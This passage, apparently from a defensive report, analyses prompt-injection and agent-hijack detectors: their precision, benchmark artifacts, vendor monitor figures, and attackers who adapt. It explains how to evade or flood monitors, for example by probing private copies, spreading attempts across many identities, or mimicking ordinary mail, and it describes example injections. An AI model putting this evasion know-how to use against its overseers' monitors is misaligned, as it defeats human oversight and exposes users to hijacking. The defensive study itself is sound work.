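| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% |

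The detector with tool counts, the monitor discussed earlier, would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one at this attack rate. With the same error rates, its precision would be much higher on the audit's test sets, at 43% where attacks make up 16% of samples and 96% where they make up 86%.

This detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard ones, so its precision falls from 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary to 3.9% if they are all hard. The 7.6% in the table reflects a test set in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard. Judging actions therefore doesn't by itself remove the problem of hard harmless sessions. An unusual but legitimate task can produce unusual calls, and these three detectors don't take the user's request as input.

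The word-frequency model is the exception in the table. It flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, so its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, its precision would be 77% when 2% of sessions are hijacked, but only 16% when 0.1% are.

The wording of the synthetic data probably explains this success. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a different set of instructions to generate each category of session, and the wording differs between categories. The token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Removing digits barely affected the model's score, because many other words also help distinguish the categories. The word-frequency model solved the benchmark while ignoring the order of the steps, although Pinjari and Saint-Germain had concluded that a detector would need to model their sequence,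 since a simple classifier built on surface features caught only 55% of attacks.

AgentDojo has a similar weakness. Five fixed attack strings appear in 99.6% of the sessions with a successful attack and in none of the sessions without an attack. A rule that searches for those strings has an AUROC of 0.998. However, the strings also appear in 95% of the sessions where the attack failed, so the rule detects injection attempts but provides almost no information about whether the agent obeyed them.

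### Tools the detector has never seen

Organisations add tools all the time, so a monitor will have to process tool calls that were absent from its training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of a growing share of the tools in the test sessions.

| Share of calls to known tools | Behaviour | Behaviour and tool counts | Order of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
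| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 | – |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

The figures are AUROCs. The detector that ranked best with familiar tools ranked worst when every tool was new, and the one that ignores tool names ranked best. False alarms also rose when every tool was new, from 4.5% to 74% of harmless sessions for the sequence model and from 19% to 66% for the model with tool counts.

Most of this damage occurs because the sequence model never learned to handle the single "unknown" token it uses for all unfamiliar tools. Every tool in the training data was known, so the token never appeared there. When the researchers replaced one in five tool names with "unknown" during training, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% no matter how many tools they later hid. The AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and performance on familiar tools did not drop.

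Thresholds can fail without any such gap. Another detector in the study converts the text of each step into a vector, so it can process tool names it has never seen. The researchers trained it on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each domain in turn. It still ranked sessions well, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959. But at its old threshold, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three domains, and in the other two it caught only 35% and 62% of attacks.

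They also tried to reset the thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain, choosing the level that reproduced the old number of alarms. This reduced false alarms for the model with tool counts, though it still flagged between 22% and 31% of harmless sessions. The same method cut the sequence model's detection to between 12% and 27% at a 2% attack rate. An operator can limit the number of alarms this way, but cannot make the detector better at choosing which sessions to flag.

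### A second benchmark

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.473 to 0.520. The model that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of the sessions without an attack and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. Unfamiliar tools can't fully explain the failure, because the word-frequency model's AUROC also fell, from 0.999 to 0.520.

The researchers then trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself and tested them on held-out user tasks. The AUROCs rose to between 0.741 and 0.996, so the detectors could separate AgentDojo's sessions when trained on them, but what they had learned from AgentDrift didn't apply there. For example, attacked sessions tend to have shorter tool outputs in AgentDrift, apparently because of how the generating model wrote them, but slightly longer ones on average in AgentDojo. An attacker also has some control over output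 length. When Abbasi and colleagues changed the length of the injected outputs in AgentDrift, detection by the model with tool counts fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the altered injections would still hijack an agent.

The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, attacks and definition of a successful hijack, so the study doesn't show which difference hurt transfer most. It covers transfer in only one direction.

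Detectors that read an agent's internal activations instead of its calls may have similar problems. *The Agent Knew* (2026) trains one on AgentDojo. It catches 88% or 89% of injected calls, depending on the agent's model, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 2% of calls were injected, about 15% of the calls it flagged would be injected. The detector distinguishes calls that obey an injection from calls by an agent that has read one and ignored it. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) finds that such detectors can rely on the position, length or formatting of the injected text. In the standard evaluation, simple statistics about the conversation reach AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, about as good as the detectors. To address this, the paper proposes training detectors on clean runs of the same tasks and on harmless text with the attack's formatting.

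### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck was the only detector in Abbasi and colleagues' comparison that worked on AgentDojo without training on it, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. This fits the idea that comparing actions with the user's request addresses the real problem more directly than learning what attacked sessions look like. However, Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so its developers may have adjusted it for that benchmark.

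With Llama, the open model, AlignmentCheck ranked sessions well but still didn't give usable alarms. Under the released rule, it caught 90% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and flagged 17.3% of sessions without an attack, so its precision would be 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% and flagged 3.8%, which would give a precision of 32% at the same attack rate. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on about 15 false alarms in 392 sessions without an attack, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 59%.

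Some of those 15 were refusals. Claude refused to answer for 174 of the AgentDojo steps, and the software counts any unreadable answer as an alarm. Leaving out the refusals lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.8%.

On AgentDrift, the same Claude version flagged 31% of harmless sessions. This may be because the benchmark has many benign sessions that are hard to classify. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to check their labels, it misclassified the hard benign sessions. An operator who chose this monitor for its AgentDojo results could get eight times as many false alarms on other tasks.

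AlignmentCheck left most failed attacks unflagged. Of the 4,987 AgentDojo sessions in which the agent had not carried out the injected task, it flagged 6.3% with Claude and 21% with Llama. A word-frequency model trained on AgentDojo flagged 31%.

Meta's own figures are better. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a report on LlamaFirewall from DeepLearning.AI, gives a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% on Meta's private test data. Those rates imply a precision of 40% if 2% of cases are attacks and 3% if 0.1% are. Meta used a different language model, Llama 4 Maverick. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, the scanner examines the agent's reasoning. Abbasi and colleagues left that reasoning blank, so their results don't apply exactly to the product. Chennabasappa and colleagues, who built the product, called the alignment checks "still experimental" in 2025.

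### Developers' figures

OpenAI and Anthropic report much lower error rates for their own monitors. The table gives the monitors' precision at two base rates, calculated with the odds formula.

| Monitor | What one decision covers | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Precision, 1 in 50 | Precision, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI guardrail, default model | A conversation | 1% | 98.6% | 67% | 9% |
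| Claude Code auto mode | A tool call | 0.4% | 94.3% | 83% | 19% |
| Codex Auto-review | An action that needs approval | 0.9% | 99.3% | 69% | 10% |

The test behind the first row used 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them with a misaligned action. The default model had a lower detection rate, 95%, but raised no false alarms on the 500 harmless conversations. By the 3/n rule, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%. Precision would then be 14% if one conversation in 1,000 contained an attack. The attacks in the documentation look easy to detect. In one, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up bank accounts.

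A high AUROC can be misleading. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4.1 nano, one of the smaller models, had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught none of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 80% of them at a rate of about 1.5%, so it had probably given its highest confidence score to more than 1% of the harmless conversations, and no threshold could separate those from the attacks.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which is enough to place the true rate for that traffic between about 0.3% and 0.5%. It measured the detection rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, which resemble what a hijacked agent might do but cover only one kind of harm.

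Errors per call also add up over a session. If they are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call produces at least one false alarm in about 9% of sessions with 23 calls. If one session in 50 is hijacked through a single call, about 18% of the sessions with an alarm would be actual hijackings, compared with 83% in the table. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce nearly the same figure.

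In an outside test, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) ran three programming agents on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks with injections present. The monitors wrongly blocked about 12% of permitted actions in Claude Code, 0.7% in Codex and 13% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. The Claude Code figure is thirty times Anthropic's own. The product had changed since Anthropic's test, and a policy written for programming may treat an ordinary bank transfer as dangerous, but an operator could see a similar difference when using a monitor on unfamiliar work.

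Vague requests cause some of these errors. On a separate set of software operations tasks, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request specifying which items the agent could change, and false blocks in Claude Code fell from 42% to 2%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which users' own instructions may not be. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. When they replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused every request that reached the second stage of checking. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, and false blocks on the AgentDojo tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

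Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would reach outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. If every hijack has to leave the sandbox to do harm, hijacks are about 14 times as common among reviewed actions as among all actions. But the reviewer can't catch a hijack that does its damage inside the sandbox.

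The 99.3% detection rate for Auto-review comes from synthetic injection cases involving outside code, stolen secrets and uploads. The rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

Trajectory Labs' evaluation gives a less favourable result, because it counted attacks that succeeded from start to finish. Auto-review cut the success rate of injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%, so it stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Many of the successful attacks involved browser tasks, which may not resemble OpenAI's synthetic cases. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

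With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. A drop from two successes to none could easily be chance, so the test shows that the models resisted the attacks but tells us almost nothing about how many hijacks the monitor would catch.

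## Attackers who probe the detector and adapt

Most of the detection rates given so far were measured on attacks that researchers chose before the test. Such a rate is an upper bound on the detection rate against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to what the detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 known attacks. An attacker who finds out which one it misses can use that one every time, and the detection rate falls from 99% to zero. The attacker can also try new attacks without losing anything, since the original hundred are still available.

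### Evasion and flooding in intrusion detection

Security researchers worked out the main ways to defeat a monitor long before language models existed. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) explain that a network monitor receives copies of packets but has to predict how the receiving computer will handle them. Computers differ in which faulty packets they accept. When two overlapping fragments of a message contained conflicting data, Windows NT kept the older data, while several other systems sometimes kept the newer. An attacker can use such differences to make the monitor and the target computer reconstruct different messages from the same traffic. The attacker can hide the attack among extra data that only the monitor accepts, or put part of the attack in packets that only the target accepts. Making the monitor stricter therefore makes the first method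 harder but the second easier. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and all four were vulnerable.

The same gap exists between an injection detector and the agent it protects. The detector may receive the extracted text of a web page while the agent works from an image of it, or the detector may read only the beginning of a document that the agent reads in full. An operator can fix these cases by giving both the same input. Text that both receive but only the agent can interpret is harder to handle. This can happen when the agent is a large multilingual model and the detector is a small classifier trained mostly on English. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a monitor needs outside information, such as the target's operating system, to resolve an ambiguous packet. An injection detector would have to predict how the agent will interpret a sentence, which probably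 requires a model about as capable as the agent.

An attack can also get through by looking normal. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied pH, an anomaly detector that learns which short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) occur in normal use. They found that an attacker can use nearly any system call as harmless filler to make a malicious sequence resemble normal ones. They modified an existing attack program so that pH did not detect it. pH also ignored the details of each call, so opening a program library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it.

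The equivalent attack in language is an injection written as ordinary correspondence, such as a hurried note from a colleague who needs a confirmation sent to a client. A monitor that checks which tool an agent calls but not the details has the same weakness as in the pH example, because it can't distinguish a payment to the wrong account from a legitimate one. But mimicry restricts the attacker to actions that the detector classifies as normal, so it works poorly for stealing money through an agent that never makes payments.

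Flooding works through false alarms. Ptacek and Newsham warn that an intruder may force a monitor to report false information and so distract the staff from the real attack. The earlier point that false-alarm rates don't depend on an attacker therefore needs qualifying, because an attacker can also write harmless text that sets off the detector. Suppose the example service's operator checks 100 alarms a day, of which 18 are real. Someone then fills public pages with harmless text that quotes well-known attacks. If this text sets off the detector in just 900 of the day's million outputs, the operator gets 1,000 alarms but can still check only 100. Choosing at random, the operator will find about two of the 18 real ones.

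Grouping near-identical alarms would defeat a crude flood, but not one with varied wording. If the detector blocks text automatically, the flood harms users directly. Ptacek and Newsham describe how attackers can trick countermeasures into acting against legitimate traffic. Similarly, someone could stop agents from reading a shared document by adding a sentence that triggers the detector. Ptacek and Newsham also point out that a network monitor "fails open", meaning traffic keeps flowing if the monitor crashes. An injection detector fails open if the application passes text through unscreened when the detector is overloaded. The tests described below all concern evasion, so it is uncertain how well flooding would work in practice.

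### The arithmetic of probing

The formula for false alarms over a whole task also applies to repeated attacks. If each variant of an attack independently has a chance p of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of n variants gets past is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the detector and sets off about 99 alarms.

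| Detection rate | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Average alarms before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 29 | 9 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,995 | 999 |

The alarms matter only if they have consequences for the attacker. Suppose the operator blocks any identity, such as an email sender, at its first alarm. Each identity then has a 1% chance of getting its first message through, so the attacker needs 100 identities on average. Getting that many is a nuisance if each requires a verified phone number, but trivial if each requires only a free email address.

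Cutting off sources at the first alarm also affects harmless senders. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, and with independent errors, 39% of them would lose access within 50 messages. If the operator waits for a third alarm, only 1.4% would, but the attacker then needs about 34 identities instead of 100. A lower false-alarm rate lets the operator be much stricter with attackers. At 0.01%, cutting off sources at the first alarm would block only 0.5% of harmless senders over 50 messages.

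None of this hinders an attacker who has a private copy of the detector. They can test thousands of variants on it without setting off alarms at the target, then send only one that passes. Wagner and Soto thought it natural to assume that attackers know how a detector works, because the code of any widely used system will eventually leak. Attackers often don't need a leak to get an injection detector, because developers have published several for anyone to download, including Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard. A variant that passes the private copy can still fail at the target, since the operator may have chosen a different threshold or retrained the model, but the attacker then needs only a handful of tries that the operator can see, instead of a hundred.

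An attacker's attempts are also rarely independent. If one attack goal in 100 always gets past a detector, however the attacker words it, and the other 99 never do, the average pass rate is 1%, but an attacker with a single goal has the same 1% chance of success after 100 attempts as after one. Published results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, suggest that real attempts fall between this extreme and independence. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that rate after about eight tries and would have been practically certain to succeed within 200, so some of the test's situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

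Correlation can also help the attacker. A detector that always gives identical text the same score will pass a successful variant every time, so the attacker only has to find one and can then use it against everyone the detector protects. An attacker who learns from failures is also more likely to succeed on the fiftieth try than on the first.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that twelve published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Most had looked nearly perfect against fixed or weak attacks. Some developers now test their own systems against attackers who adapt.

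Google DeepMind has published some of the most detailed tests of adaptive attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who plants text in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.0 reveal a user's passport number. They used three automated search methods against eight defences. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared attacks developed without the defence in place with adaptive attacks, which were developed against it. The adaptive attacks did as well or better in 16 combinations. The largest increase was against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model will distrust it. One search method's success rate against it rose from 18% to 82%.

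Four of the eight defences were detectors. The table gives the highest success rate that any of the three search methods achieved. An attack counts as successful only if Gemini obeyed it and the detector missed it.

| Detector | How it decides | Attacks developed without it | Attacks developed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
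| Self-reflection | Gemini judges the retrieved text and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Another model compares the response with the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Another model compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

In two rows, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the non-adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that the search for attacks can get poor guidance from a defended model and fail even though good attacks exist. Someone who tested the retrieved-data classifier only with adaptive attacks would have reported an attack success rate of at most 14.8%, but an attack developed without the classifier succeeded 68.2% of the time. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, and an operator should report the worst result across both kinds of test.

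The user-instruction classifier did best by far. It is a kind of action monitor that never reads the untrusted text, so its result supports the case for judging actions. But the attacks were easy to detect in this setting, because a user who asks for a meeting summary has given no reason to edit the calendar. Shi and colleagues think their classifiers are probably overfitted to such simple attacks. A low attack success rate also doesn't show that a monitor is usable, since one that flags everything would stop every attack.

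Tests with fixed attacks also overstated the progress between versions of Gemini. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injection, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when the researchers searched for new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one in the calendar scenario succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% for the older model. In an email scenario, the best attack's success rate fell further, from 99.8% to 53.6%. Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information reduced the success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate for the older model was 10.8%, so most of the protection in the calendar scenario came from the warning.

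In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, which included better classifiers. It considers even a 1% rate a meaningful risk. These rates count individual attacks, so the share of environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded may be much higher. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% success rate would give a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

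In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack on a browser agent using Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that this result depends on auto mode's two detectors. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% of such scenarios. This bound applies only if future attacks resemble those in the test, and an attacker who adapts will try to find attacks that differ from them.

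OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model can test an injection in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning, and revise the injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email from the attacking model that got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to find weaknesses first. The article gives no success rates, so readers can't judge how much the fixes helped.

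#### A public challenge

The best evidence about human attackers comes from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a contest run by Microsoft and academic researchers. The 839 participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to trick it into sending a message of its own, making 461,640 attempts in two phases. They knew which defence was in place, learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and faced no penalty for failing.

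The organisers later replayed 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool, and measured how many each detector caught. The table compares these results with what teams achieved during the contest. The third column covers one level, in which teams also had to use the injected email to steal a figure from another message. The last column averages over all levels and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

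| Defence | Attacks caught in the replay | Teams that beat it | Average tries before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76% | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 99.7% | 17% | – |

TaskTracker checks whether a model's internal activations change after the model reads an email. The combined defence in the contest also included spotlighting, but the 99.7% figure is for the three detectors alone.

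The judge caught 99.4% of the replayed attacks, yet about a third of the teams that tried to beat it succeeded. Many of the replayed attacks came from teams working against other defences, so they were largely not adapted to the judge, and the 99.4% figure was a poor guide to how it would do against people trying to beat it. But the teams that beat the judge needed nearly six times as many tries as those that beat the text classifier, which would be a real obstacle if failed tries were penalised.

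The number of tries also varied far more than it would if each try had the same independent chance of success. In that case the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, but for the text classifier the average was 89 and the standard deviation 426. Some teams succeeded quickly while others needed thousands of tries, so an operator who planned around the average would underestimate the skilled attackers.

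Attacks that evaded the detectors were less likely to work. In the first phase, 12% of the detected emails would have achieved the full goal, compared with under 2% of the undetected ones. If detection and effectiveness had been unrelated, about 3% of all submissions would have succeeded, but only 0.8% did. Attackers apparently had to make their instructions less direct to evade the detectors. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they combine results from different defences and some undetected emails may not have been serious attacks.

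For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. No attempt succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined. But the organisers had changed too many things at once to say which change helped, and there were only a quarter as many attempts as in the first phase. Second-phase attacks were harder for some detectors to catch. The original text classifier caught 42% of them, and the judge's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%.

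Attacks may depend less on human effort in future. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 generate 500 new attacks from a summary of the successful techniques, without any feedback from the target. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2, with no detector in place. Shi and colleagues estimated that finding a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash costs under $10.

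### Whether a 99% filter is worth having

In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, an article on its automated attacks, Google says it doesn't expect a single defence to solve the problem and recommends combining several. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title about that article, objects that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, because the attacker's whole aim is to find the remaining 1% and one success is enough to lose the user's private data.

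Defenders reply that a filter doesn't have to be perfect if it makes attacks harder. OpenAI compares injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and aims to keep making attacks harder to carry out. Shi and colleagues add that combined defences may force attackers to use methods that are easier to detect.

Willison's conclusion is too strong for attackers who don't adapt. At the 19% success rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, a filter that catches 99% of attacks would cut the example service's hijacks from about four a day to one every 26 days. Most injections that Google found on the public web used none of the more advanced methods, so most attackers may not adapt. But if an attacker has a private copy of the filter, or buys a working attack variant from someone who has one, the filter provides no protection against that person's attacks.

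The defenders' reply depends on someone noticing the failed tries. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the example service has about 10,000 false alarms a day, and chance alone would change that number by about 100 from day to day. An attacker's 99 failed tries would not stand out from this variation. At a rate of 0.001%, the service has only about 10 false alarms a day, so 99 more would be obvious. Counting alarms by source helps even at the higher rate, because a harmless sender of 50 messages causes half a false alarm on average. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the tries over many identities.

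Layering detectors helps, but much less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because real filters tend to miss the same attacks. If two filters each missed 1% of attacks and their errors were independent, together they would miss one attack in 10,000, and an attacker would need 10,000 tries on average instead of 100. In the LLMail-Inject replay, the three detectors together missed 0.3% of attacks, five times the roughly 0.06% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the other defences to the judge roughly halved the share of teams that succeeded, from 32% to 17%. False alarms also add up if any one detector can block a message.

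Willison is right about a filter that is the only barrier between a determined attacker and something valuable, but the defenders are right when the filter is private, false alarms are rare and new identities are hard to obtain. His objection also matters much less if the system limits what a hijacked agent can do, because an injection that gets past the filter then needn't cause a serious loss.

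### How adaptation lowers precision

Evasion lowers precision because it removes true alarms and leaves the false ones. PromptShield catches 65% of attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which would give the example service 13 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. If attackers adapt until the detector catches only 10% of attacks, true alarms fall to two a day and precision falls from 1.3% to 0.2%. Total alarms drop by only 1%, so the operator is unlikely to notice.

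In response, the operator may lower the threshold to catch the new variants. If this restores the detection rate to 65% but raises the false-alarm rate to 1%, the detector again produces 13 true alarms a day, but with ten times as many false alarms (10,000), and precision is 0.13%. Shi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a detector that tracks a model's attention, meaning which parts of its input the model draws on. By changing the threshold, they raised the detection rate to 87% for one kind of automated attack and 69% for another, but the false-alarm rate on harmless emails rose to as much as 10%.

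The more closely attackers imitate ordinary mail, the more ordinary mail a detector that uses only the text has to flag to catch the same share of attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that real emails usually contain instructions, and that text classifiers may be unable to distinguish these from attacks with the same surface features. If the two are indistinguishable, the detector flags both at the same rate, and its precision equals the base rate of attacks. To do better, it would need other information, such as who sent the message or whether the user asked for the action.

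Probing can briefly raise a detector's precision. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, an attacker who makes 99 tries that the detector catches in one day raises the example service's precision from 64% to 92%. The hundredth try may then succeed without raising an alarm, even though an operator who judged the detector by its precision would think it was working unusually well that day.

### What to test

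An operator should first find out whether outsiders can query the detector. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn what happened to the message, but one who can open an account with the same service can send the message there and see what happens. Testers should therefore have the same access as an ordinary customer. They should report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries and the number of alarms before the first success, because a single average doesn't show how much persistence helps.

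An attacker learns more from a numerical score than from a plain refusal, because the score shows whether a change to the text brought it closer to passing. But hiding scores isn't enough. In Google's tests on undefended Gemini 2.0, the most consistent of three search methods used only the model's text output, and the two with access to probability scores usually needed more queries. Operators can measure how much feedback helps attackers by giving one group of testers the scores, another only the block messages, and a third no feedback.

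If the detector is a public model or a commercial filter with many customers, testers should develop attacks on a separate copy and then send each one to the deployed system once. This measures how well the detector handles attackers who refine their attacks in private. An operator who has retrained the detector or changed its threshold can run the same test to see whether fewer attacks transfer from the copy to the deployed system.

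Operators should test per-source limits against attackers who use many identities. Testers can spread their attempts over 10, 100 and 1,000 accounts to see when the alarms stop standing out. The operator should also apply the same limits to a record of harmless traffic and count how many ordinary senders would have been cut off. For web pages, the natural source to limit is the host, but an attacker may be able to get a new one for the price of a domain name.

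## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

Cutting off a sender at the first alarm is one of the harshest responses. An operator can also log the alarm, remove the suspicious text, ask the user, stop the task or send the alarm to an analyst. A mild response disrupts little when the alarm is false but may prevent little harm when it is real. The best choice depends on how much disruption a response would cause, how much harm it would prevent and how likely the alarm is to be real.

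### The available responses

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing | None at the time, though the record may expose the attacker later |
| Remove the text | The agent works without something it may need | Nearly all, if the removed part contains the whole injection |
| Ask the user | An interruption | Depends on whether the user recognises the attack |
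| Stop the task | The user loses the task or has to restart it | Nearly all, if the stop comes before the damage |
| Send it to an analyst | Minutes of paid time, plus a delay if the agent waits | Depends on the analyst's judgement and on whether the agent waits |

Some of these responses have milder versions. Claude Code's warning about suspicious tool output leaves the text in place, so a false alarm loses no information, but a real injection still reaches the model. When Claude Code's action monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore usually causes only a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands control to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

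Stopping a task may not be enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, notes that ending a task doesn't cancel access tokens the agent has already passed to another service, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. An operator has to be able to end the task and cancel its tokens. The guide allows automatic responses only if people have approved them in advance and their effects are narrow.

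### When acting pays

Let p be the probability that a flagged item is an attack, C the cost of acting on a harmless item, and M the average loss that acting on an attack prevents. If the operator acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the operator does nothing, it is pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M).

If the operator knows nothing about an alarm except that it occurred, p is the detector's precision.

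Suppose the example service, which receives 20 injections in a million tool outputs a day, loses $1 of work when it wrongly blocks an output and $10,000 when a hijack succeeds. These costs are invented. If 5% of the injections that the detector misses succeed, each missed injection costs $500 on average. Blocking a flagged output then saves money on average when p, the probability that the output is an injection, is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. An automatic block can therefore be worthwhile even if more than 99% of alarms are false. Axelsson's guess that people tolerate at most half of alarms being false doesn't apply here, because no person has to decide whether to believe the alarm.

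With a detection rate of 90%, blocking prevents $9,000 of losses a day. False blocks cost $1,000 a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and $10,000 at 1%, so blocking saves money only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.9%.

The detection rate is the same in all these figures, but in practice lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the detection rate. The next table uses the error rates that Jacob and colleagues measured for PromptShield.

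| False-alarm rate | Attacks blocked a day | Losses prevented | Cost of false blocks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5 | $4,750 | $500 | $4,250 |
| 0.1% | 13.1 | $6,530 | $1,000 | $5,530 |
| 0.5% | 17.6 | $8,780 | $5,000 | $3,780 |
| 1% | 19.0 | $9,480 | $10,000 | −$520 |

The best of these settings is 0.1%. At 0.5%, precision is 0.35%, still above the 0.2% limit. But moving from 0.1% to 0.5% adds 4,000 false alarms and only 4.5 true ones, so 0.11% of the added alarms are real, which is below the limit. An operator choosing a threshold should apply the limit to the alarms that a lower threshold would add, because precision over all alarms can stay above the limit even when the added alarms produce a net loss.

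The agent's own resistance to injections matters as much as the detector. If 19% of injections succeeded, the rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, the original detector, which catches 90% of attacks, would prevent $34,200 of losses a day. Blocking would then save money overall even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 0.09% succeeded, as with Anthropic's latest models, the detector would prevent only $162 of losses a day, and blocking would lose money even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Evasion also reduces the benefit of blocking. If attackers adapt until the detector catches only two attacks a day, blocking prevents $1,000 of losses a day and breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

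The rule also assumes that every false block costs the same. A user who loses ten outputs in a morning may abandon the product, which costs the operator far more than $10. Because false alarms cluster on particular users and kinds of text, the real cost is probably higher than an estimate based on the average.

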